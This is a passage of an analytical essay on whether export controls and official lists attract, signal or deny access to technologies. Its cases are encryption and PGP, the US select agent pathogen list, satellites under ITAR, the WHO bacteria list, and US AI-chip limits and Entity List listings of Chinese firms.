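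Hoffman and colleagues list Sun, RSA and PGP among American companies that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad. RSA also announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese government scientists developing new encryption software. The Export Council's subcommittee concluded that American policy had fostered encryption skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. In these cases American companies moved work abroad to get around the limit. This is a denial effect, even though the companies losing access to foreign markets were sellers rather than buyers.

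### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann said he would share it only with fellow Americans, but copies soon spread abroad. US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and a federal grand jury in California examined the case. In 1996 prosecutors declined to bring charges and gave no reason.

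This looks like a good case for the signal effect. PGP was initially obscure, few users could judge its quality, and anyone who wanted it could still get it for free during the investigation. Someone who read that the government was pursuing its author might well have concluded that the government could not break it. The publicity could also have made people aware of email encryption who had never thought about it.

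But there is no good count of PGP's users before and after the investigation became public, so nobody can say how much difference the investigation made. PGP was also, according to Jarvis and Martin, the first high-profile encryption program of its kind, and Denning attributes its widespread use partly to its availability on the Internet. The prospect of losing access to encryption had already helped PGP before the investigation. Jarvis and Martin write that Zimmermann sped up his work because Congress might restrict encryption, and that then-Senator Joe Biden had put language into a bill saying that the government should be able to recover the text of messages.

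The FBI's computer team encountered encryption in 2% of 350 cases in 1994 (about 7) and in 5 to 6% of 500 cases in 1996 (25 to 30). The figures cover every kind of encryption, and computers and email were spreading quickly at the time, so the effect of the investigation can't be isolated from them.

The investigation may also have discouraged other programmers. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in 1994 that the government benefited from leaving the law vague, because people who had the right to export encryption were afraid to do so. MIT Press nevertheless published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the publication.

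### How much business American companies lost

The Computer Systems Policy Project, a coalition of the chief executives of twelve leading American computer companies, said that the export controls could put $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue at risk by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years and concluded that the controls were "indefensible".

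The National Research Council was far more cautious. It wrote that the cost was hard to estimate with any confidence. It considered a few million dollars a year a plausible minimum for the affected market and expected the figure to grow. The first of the two large estimates came from companies that wanted the rules relaxed. The Council had no products to sell, and the congressional mandate for its study did not depend on finding large losses.

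Sales of foreign encryption products cannot account for the billions of dollars that American companies were estimated to have lost. Check Point took in $43.8 million in the first quarter of 1999, a rate of about $175 million a year, and much of that had little to do with encryption. Data Fellows had sales of $14.1 million in 1997. The large estimates could be right only if American companies were losing sales of whole computer systems because the encryption in them was too weak.

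American companies did lose some sales because of the limits. The Export Council's subcommittee called encryption a "checklist item" for many business customers, who would reject a product without it. But the 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, and Denning put the American share of general-purpose software sold on foreign markets at about 75%. Losses as large as the industry described should have been easier to see. Total losses were probably higher than the National Research Council's minimum, because a single large contract could exceed it.

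The prospect of lost business nevertheless influenced policymakers in Washington. Jarvis and Martin argue that the deciding factor in ending key escrow was the industry's warning that the policy would limit its growth abroad. They base this on documents and about a dozen interviews, and acknowledge that their interviewees may have been defending their own records.

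## Dangerous pathogens and communications satellites as listed items

Export officials rated computers in MTOPS and encryption in bits, but governments also restrict many things by name. The US select agent list covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, which laboratories may keep only with federal approval. The US Munitions List covers weapons and military equipment, and from 1999 to 2014 it also included ordinary communications satellites. American research on anthrax and Ebola grew after the government tightened the rules for listed pathogens, while American satellite makers lost customers to European and Chinese rivals. Pathogen researchers received a lot of new public money at about the same time, but satellite makers had to do more paperwork without any new funding.

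### How a pathogen gets onto the list

In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris, who had trained in microbiology and was linked to the white supremacist organisation Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection. He had faked a laboratory's letterhead, but no law stopped him from owning the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that designed the resulting scheme, describes in *Pathogen Security* how Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of dangerous agents.

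The list took effect in April 1997 with more than 40 entries. Officials picked them from an existing export-control list kept by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments. In choosing, the officials considered how severe a disease each agent caused, whether treatments existed and whether anyone had already made the agent into a weapon. A specialist would therefore have learned little from the new list.

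At first, only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people, including convicted felons and nationals of states that sponsored terrorism, from possessing listed agents. A second law, in June 2002, required every laboratory that held a listed agent to register and have the government screen its staff. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval.

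*Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) reports that the list grew to 79 agents by 2008. In 2012 officials cut it to 66 and put the 13 they considered most dangerous in a new top tier, Tier 1, with stricter security. They have since added two agents to that tier and removed none, and they have never published criteria for taking an agent off the list. Some agents may therefore stay on it after better vaccines or treatments have made them less dangerous, much as old MTOPS limits continued to cover computers that had become ordinary.

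Dual-use research of concern is a separate category that covers experiments rather than organisms. A federal advisory board defined it as research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to do harm. A 2024 White House policy extended this approach to pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It describes them by virulence, transmissibility and enhancement, which is closer to a capability threshold than a list of names is. But *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) points out that the government would need legislation to cover research it does not fund.

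### Why the biodefence money came

In October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and members of Congress, causing 22 infections and five deaths. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the letters shaped President Bush's view of the threat after 11 September, because terrorists now seemed to be using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory for about 30 years and so did not need a government list to learn about anthrax.

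The anthrax letters led to both the stricter rules and the money, so the growth in research can easily be mistaken for an effect of the list. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that funding for work on select agents "shot through the roof". Anthrax had been on the list since 1997, but the surge came only after the attacks. In the seven years after 2000, American output of anthrax papers rose from about 2.5 times that of the next most productive country to more than 12 times. Access to American grants explains that widening gap much better than the list does, because foreign scientists could read the list too.

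Research on other pathogens also followed events. Sweileh (2017), in *Global research trends of World Health Organization's top eight emerging pathogens*, found that publications peaked early for SARS and late for Ebola. The SARS peak came after the 2003 outbreak and about a decade before the US government listed the virus. Listing did not keep interest high either. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* reports that papers on anthrax vaccines peaked at 77 in 2006, even though anthrax stayed on the list and entered Tier 1 in 2012.

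### Anthrax and Ebola research under the new rules

Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study of the rules' effects in 2010. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws, looking at who wrote them, which institutions worked together and how much federal money went into the field. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not on the list.

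Many scientists had feared that the laws would drive people away. Some prominent researchers announced that they were leaving, but the study found no mass exodus (summarised in CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, 2010). The number of papers a year rose, as did the numbers of authors and institutions. US Army laboratories collaborated more. Work with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for some kinds of anthrax research.

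Each paper, however, cost far more. The figures below are as Morse reports them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (listed) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (listed) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

These ratios also roughly indicate how much funding grew. If the number of anthrax papers rose while funding per paper rose 5.7-fold, annual funding must have risen more than 5.7-fold. Ebola funding must have more than doubled.

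Dias and colleagues estimate that the cost of select agent research rose two- to fivefold. Costs also rose for the unlisted bacterium, and dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. These figures probably still overstate the effect of the rules. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Papers also appear some years after the grants that pay for them, so a sudden increase in funding temporarily lowers the ratio of papers to funding even if no rule changes.

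Researchers were sure the rules slowed them down. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, accepted the regulations as "the price of doing business". She told Grant that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter a top-security laboratory. Newcomers now waited six to nine months just to enter the less secure laboratory where they trained for it.

One of the study's results could reflect a signal effect. Even after controlling for funding, Dias and colleagues found an influx of new scientists into work with the live listed pathogens, but not with *Klebsiella*. Perhaps the newcomers took the designation as a sign that the field mattered. But the anthrax letters had made that far more obvious to everyone a few months earlier, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Many of the newcomers soon left. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after their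 degrees.

Later work has mostly documented the burdens without measuring them. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed scientists, safety officers and public health staff. Some institutions had stopped supporting select agent research because of the cost, and delays could push researchers towards unregulated topics. Scientists also complained that the dual-use policies stigmatised their work. If so, the label made the research less attractive to some of the people best able to do it. There were too few interviews to show how common any of this was.

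Wells and colleagues also argue that listing discourages research, but in their data the most strictly regulated agents are more likely to have vaccines and treatments. *Trimming tiers* reports that vaccines have been developed for 73% of Tier 1 agents, which face the strictest rules, and 37.5% of the others. For treatments, the figures are 73% and 12.5%. These differences don't show that listing encourages research, because the Tier 1 label dates only from 2012. Governments had worried about smallpox, plague and anthrax for decades before that, and this worry led them both to pay for vaccines and to put these agents in the top tier.

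There is also little sign that the list helped criminals find targets. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents, and none involved a theft. Better locks and staff screening may have prevented thefts that listing would otherwise have encouraged, so this is only weak evidence that the list was harmless.

### Al-Qaeda's message about its enemies' warnings

The best-known example of an attention effect comes from a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked these weapons, dangerous as they were, until "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make.

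Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion in 2001. The seller said they had been stolen from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna trace what followed in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri and Atif started a biological weapons programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, was working in a laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion forced the group to abandon it. An American commission later found that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had first thought, but there is no evidence that it ever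 produced a weapon.

Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent an American role in the idea, which makes the message unusually good evidence on that point. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how little anthrax it would take to kill half of Washington. A photograph of that broadcast was reportedly found in Afghanistan.

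George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be partly right, since American officials were also reacting to that attack. Harmouch (2026) says al-Qaeda's leaders had long wanted such weapons, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Al-Qaeda's structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee for them. At most, then, the warnings steered a group that already wanted such weapons towards one kind.

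The message also concerns speeches more than lists. Zawahiri was struck by officials saying that the weapons were easy to make, a claim that was not in the select agent list, which had been in force for two years by then. His message supports Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, but it cannot show how often warnings have this effect. Groups that ignored the same warnings had no reason to write about it, and the warnings may also have led governments to take precautions that stopped other attacks.

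### How satellites became munitions again

The United States had treated commercial satellites as munitions for most of the time since 1976. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, explains that the government moved them to the Commerce Department's more lenient dual-use list in 1996. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, and insurers demanded an explanation before they would cover further launches. Engineers from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped investigate this failure and an earlier one. Members of Congress feared that the engineers had helped China improve its missiles, and in 1998 Congress passed a law that returned satellites to the munitions list in 1999.

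Congress was therefore worried about what China could learn about rockets. Buyers learned nothing new about the satellites from the listing, because it covered all of them and their parts, whatever their quality. Most buyers were large operators with their own engineers, who were unlikely to rely on an export category to judge a purchase of $200 million to $500 million. Given the conditions required for a signal effect, there was probably almost none here.

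The paperwork changed much more. The munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), required State Department approval before a manufacturer could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, arrange insurance or ship a satellite to a foreign launch site. A foreign satellite with American parts could also be subject to the rules, which gave European manufacturers a reason to avoid those parts.

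In 2011 the State and Defense departments reported that commercial communications satellites could conditionally be removed from the munitions list without threatening national security (Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011)). Most moved back to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. The return was only partial because Congress insisted on keeping the ban on sales to China.

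### How far the American share fell

Every estimate shows that the American share of the satellite market fell after the 1999 listing, but the figures vary widely. Hoffner cites a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The other figures come from The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, Mowry's trade-press column *A Strangled Industry* (2000), and two news reports by Issue Number One and Breaking Defense.

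| Reported by | What the share measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing revenue, by year of launch | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (mid-2000s) |
| Mowry | New contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| Issue Number One | Satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) |
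| Breaking Defense | "Space commerce" | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |

Mowry's figure usefully counts contracts when customers signed them, but it covers only seven months, a short period for such a small market. World revenue of about $10 billion a year pays for only 20 to 50 large satellites, so a few orders could change the share by ten percentage points.

The revenue figures have the opposite problem, because companies record revenue when a satellite is launched, typically two or three years after the order. Hoffner points out that much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when the munitions rules still applied. This means the comparison is largely between two periods under the munitions list, and the listing can explain the fall only if officials applied it more strictly in the second period.

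Hoffner's most damaging objection is that the American share began recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, above its late-1990s level, while satellites were still on the munitions list. Most studies that blamed the list used figures that ended before the recovery. Hoffner concedes that the share might have been even higher without the rules, but they didn't prevent American companies from leading the market.

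The telecommunications crash is a better explanation for part of the fall. The slump was worldwide, but it could lower the American share because it hit American customers especially hard. The satellite phone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its planned satellite network. The Space Review reports that American manufacturers' average annual revenue was 35% lower in 2001–03 than in 1996–2000, and that the downturn was worse for them than for their competitors.

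European governments also wanted a space industry of their own. France partly owned Alcatel, the manufacturer that gained most, and many satellite operators belonged partly to governments that treated purchases as foreign policy. Nobody seems to have measured how much this support contributed, and The Space Review called for more research on it. Europe was also developing its Galileo navigation satellites, which it had reasons to pursue regardless of American export rules.

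Still, the rules cost American companies some sales. No Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American export rules between 1999 and the mid-2000s, and The Space Review puts the loss at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. China also developed its own satellite model and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. Both effects came from denying China American satellites, whereas buyers in friendly countries left because of delays. Arabsat, a traditional Lockheed Martin customer, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium.

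In the Air Force study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 17% of foreign sales but only 1% of total American space revenue. The companies wanted looser rules, so this figure may be too high. Some of the industry's other figures are plainly wrong. Issue Number One reported an industry association's figure that the rules cost American companies $20.8 billion a year, about twice the 2004 revenue of all the world's commercial satellite manufacturers. Breaking Defense reports nearly the same amount from the same association, but as the total for 1999 to 2009.

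### Selling satellites as "ITAR-free"

In 2002 Alcatel began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, meaning one with no American parts that fell under the munitions rules. Foreign encryption companies had made a similar pitch against American software in the 1990s. The satellite's main attraction was that a Chinese rocket could launch it. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) quotes an American executive who complained that foreign competitors could use China's cheap Long March rockets while his company could not.

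Alcatel's market share doubled from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, but this may not be evidence that the "ITAR-free" slogan worked. The first ITAR-free satellite did not reach orbit until April 2005. If the share measures revenue in the year of launch, as most industry figures do, all of Alcatel's growth up to 2004 came from other satellites.

The slogan did impress American officials. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained in 2010 that European companies were using it to attract customers, scientists and engineers. In a government survey covering 2009 to 2012, 223 American companies, about 20% of respondents, said export rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products. Slightly more said foreign customers had avoided American parts or designed them out. According to Hoffner, some congressional staff considered ITAR-free satellites the most persuasive argument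 for reform.

By the time the reform took effect, hardly anyone was selling ITAR-free satellites. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped its ITAR-free models by 2013. The State Department also found that the most profitable model had always contained controlled parts, for which some American suppliers had neglected to get licences. Some buyers had therefore paid to avoid American rules but were still subject to them.

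### Lists with and without money

Pathogen laboratories and satellite makers both complained of delays, inspections and extra staff, but only the laboratories received large grants for work on the listed items. Scientists who wanted the new biodefence money had to accept the rules that came with the pathogens. A Canadian satellite operator gained nothing by waiting for State Department approval, and it could get a comparable satellite from Europe. This difference explains why pathogen research grew while the satellite makers lost customers, even if listing made neither technology more attractive.

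Some laboratories decided that listed pathogens were not worth the trouble, even with the funding. *Conducting biodefense-related research in a highly regulated academic environment* argues that the rules harmed the extent and quality of the work, although funds had become easier to get. The two lists are also only loosely comparable, because the government chose which research to support, while satellite customers spent their own money on a commercial service.

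A list published by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2017 provides a closer test of the effect of naming alone. It named 12 bacteria for which new treatments were urgently needed because of growing resistance to antibiotics. The list restricted no one and was meant to attract research. Robledo Almonacid, Lombardo and colleagues (2025), in *The WHO's critical bacteria list*, used a language model to sort 29,231 papers on three listed and three unlisted bacteria, covering the five years before and after publication of the list.

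Research on new treatments for the listed bacteria rose by only 2% to 10%. Reports of resistant strains showed no statistically significant change, and vaccines and other immunisation strategies remained the subject of less than 2% of papers. The model identified only about half of the papers on new treatments that human reviewers found, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. The bacteria were also well known to specialists before 2017, so specialists had little to learn from the WHO's list. In 2024 the WHO published a second list with almost the same bacteria.

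## Limits on AI chips and the listing of Chinese companies

Since October 2022 the US government has required exporters to get a licence to send certain AI chips to China, based on a formula much like the old MTOPS rating. It has also added Chinese chip designers and AI developers to the Entity List, which already covered several Chinese supercomputing centres. Chinese orders for chips, state investment and the share prices of some companies on the list have risen sharply since then. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, and demand for AI chips then rose sharply worldwide.

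### How the chip limits work

Under the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department would normally refuse a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections make training less efficient.

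The A100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials had evidently based the limits on a chip that AI laboratories had been using for two years, so those laboratories learned very little from the limits.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer, much faster H100. According to *The H20 Problem*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later compliant chip, the H20.

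In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange condition and adopted two other measures, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows.

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each step as two operations.
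- Performance density = TPP ÷ the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China under this second rule. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* gives its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is 148 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8, or 2,368. Dividing this by the chip's area, about 814 square millimetres, gives a performance density of 2.9. The table shows the limits that applied to data-centre chips bound for China.

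| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice and a 25-day review |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice and a 25-day review |
| Any other combination | | None under this rule |

The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice. It would have needed a notice if it had performed 300 trillion operations per second instead of 296.

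The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each below the TPP limit, into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. A buyer who tries this with low-density chips has to pay for much more silicon to get the same amount of computing. The MTOPS rules had no such safeguard against clusters of ordinary computers.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

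Nvidia's product line for China is the clearest example of avoidance in these cases. The ratings below come from applying the 2023 formula to Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 gigabytes per second (2022 rule) |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 600 gigabytes per second (2022 rule) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
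| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The last three chips each came within 4% of a different limit, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Chinese designers did much the same, because they needed a Taiwanese factory that followed American rules. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that the Shanghai company Biren had cut its chip's data-exchange rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second.

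The formula also leaves out memory. The H20 could read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the standard H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, so the H20 was much better for that purpose than its TPP indicates.

As with MTOPS, the rating comes from the manufacturer's own published figures, so engineers learned nothing new from it. The restriction showed how worried US officials were, which might matter more to another government than to an engineer.

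American policy then changed repeatedly. Washington required licences for the H20 in April 2025, relented that summer, and said in December that it would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an improved H100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the existing controls, if fully enforced, would leave a 23.6-fold performance gap, and that proposed changes would reduce it to 3.54-fold. The first estimate is about 6.7 times the second, which matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. The same study found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. Under a fixed limit, the best permitted chip therefore falls further behind the newest chips every year. Officials had kept raising the MTOPS limits, by contrast, to keep up with ordinary computers.

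### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Chinese developers could therefore rent restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia or elsewhere.

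A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closed this route. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. That is the combined TPP of about 760 H100s, a small number by the standards of leading AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, and that centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need licences too. The rule also formally withdrew most of a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration had declined to enforce, including an export category for the weights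 of some AI models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the products "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips", using the administration's new name for AI. If such a label attracted buyers, customers who could still rent the chips freely should have been willing to pay more. But the rent for Nvidia's B300, one of its most powerful chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). By then, Asian data centres were approaching American companies to replace their Chinese customers. The prices fit a loss of Chinese demand and show no sign of a signal effect, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence, and new supply could also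 have lowered them.

### Orders, stockpiles and smuggled chips

Chinese companies bought large quantities of the permitted chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025.

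These buyers bought chips that Nvidia had slowed down to avoid the restriction. They wanted the best chips they could legally get, and they expected the rules to tighten, as they did in October 2023 and April 2025. When DeepSeek suddenly became popular in early 2025, Chinese companies also needed more chips to run its models. Stockpiling and new uses explain the orders even if the restricted label added no appeal.

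Restricted chips also reached China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about a million chips if each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling and its share of the server.

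Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from customs records. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it shipped the server, so a Taiwanese machine that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Prices are more telling, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical for a machine full of AI chips. Nanos and colleagues infer that at least $11 billion worth entered this way in 2026. The true figure for restricted chips could be lower, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers and an expensive machine could contain chips that Washington had licensed. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out any chips that smugglers kept out of the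 records.

Smuggling proves that buyers wanted the chips badly, but not that the ban made them want the chips more. The best-documented buyer is Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 a White House official accused it of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The US government said Moonshot had bought some of Nvidia's Blackwell systems and rented time on others abroad. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) notes that the company would have had to evade Chinese import controls as well as American export controls.

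Moonshot reportedly wanted still more Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4, because it would be significantly larger than K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). Prestige is an unlikely motive, since Moonshot is a Chinese company and its own government was pressing it to use Chinese chips.

Others tried to manage with fewer chips. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models to train their own. This technique, called distillation, partly makes up for scarce computing power, so its use is also a denial effect.

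### State money and Huawei's chips

China's main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The 2024 round was the first after the chip limits began. It was 69% larger than the 2019 round, which was 47% larger than the first. The limits may well have made the 2024 round larger, but the fund was already eight years old when they began. In January 2025 the government added a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan.

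Huawei, the telecommunications company that makes China's leading AI chips, announced its first Ascend AI processors in 2018. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2019. The work therefore began before the US restricted supply, as it did for the processors in the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. The controls did more to increase Huawei's later output, because customers who could not rely on Nvidia needed another supplier. The head of US export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the 910C, in 2026.

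Some of this production relied on foreign components. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain over two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that make up a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each 910C contains two dies, so these were enough for about a million chips, more than the 2026 target. Huawei also depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory, which *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified as the main bottleneck. Washington had restricted exports of that memory in December 2024.

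Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, shows the role of shortage more clearly. Its revenue rose from about 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.88 billion in the first half of 2025. The company was on the Entity List in both periods, having been added in December 2022, but by 2025 Chinese AI companies needed many more chips and Nvidia's supply had become unreliable. Later that year the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, which left more customers for local chip makers. Some of their growth would therefore have occurred even if the US government had allowed every sale.

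### Whether investors treat the Entity List as a mark of quality

The US government adds organisations to the Entity List when it has "reasonable cause to believe" that they are involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A mediocre company can therefore qualify by supplying the Chinese army, and technical excellence alone may not lead to a listing. Some people argue that Chinese investors read a listing as an American endorsement, since Washington would be unlikely to restrict a company that posed no threat, but the official criterion offers limited support for that inference.

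Being listed also hurts companies. Moore Threads, a Beijing designer of graphics chips, cut jobs within weeks of being added to the list in October 2023. Two years later its shares rose by 425% on their first day of trading in Shanghai. That rise is weak evidence for the endorsement theory, because MetaX, a similar company that was not on the list, floated twelve days later and did even better. Two other pairs of companies floated in Hong Kong within days of each other.

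| Companies | On the Entity List | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics-chip designers, Shanghai, December 2025 | Moore Threads: 425% | MetaX: 693% |
| Graphics-chip designers, Hong Kong, January 2026 | Biren: 76% | Iluvatar CoreX: 8% |
| AI model developers, Hong Kong, January 2026 | Zhipu: 13% | MiniMax: 109% |

In two of the three pairs, the company that Washington had not listed had the larger first-day gain. First-day gains are a crude measure because they depend on how low the banks set the offer price, and any appeal of the label could already have raised that price. All six shares rose, so investors wanted Chinese AI shares in general, but there is no consistent premium for companies that Washington had listed.

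An investor could also take a company's listing as a sign that Beijing would protect it with subsidies and government orders, and favour it for that reason without thinking that its products were better. That bet on Chinese policy would make sense even if the American officials had misjudged the technology.

Zhipu (also called Z.AI), a Beijing developer of language models, is the most interesting case because its funding is well documented. The US government listed it in January 2025 and accused it of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. In March it announced investments of more than 1 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu.

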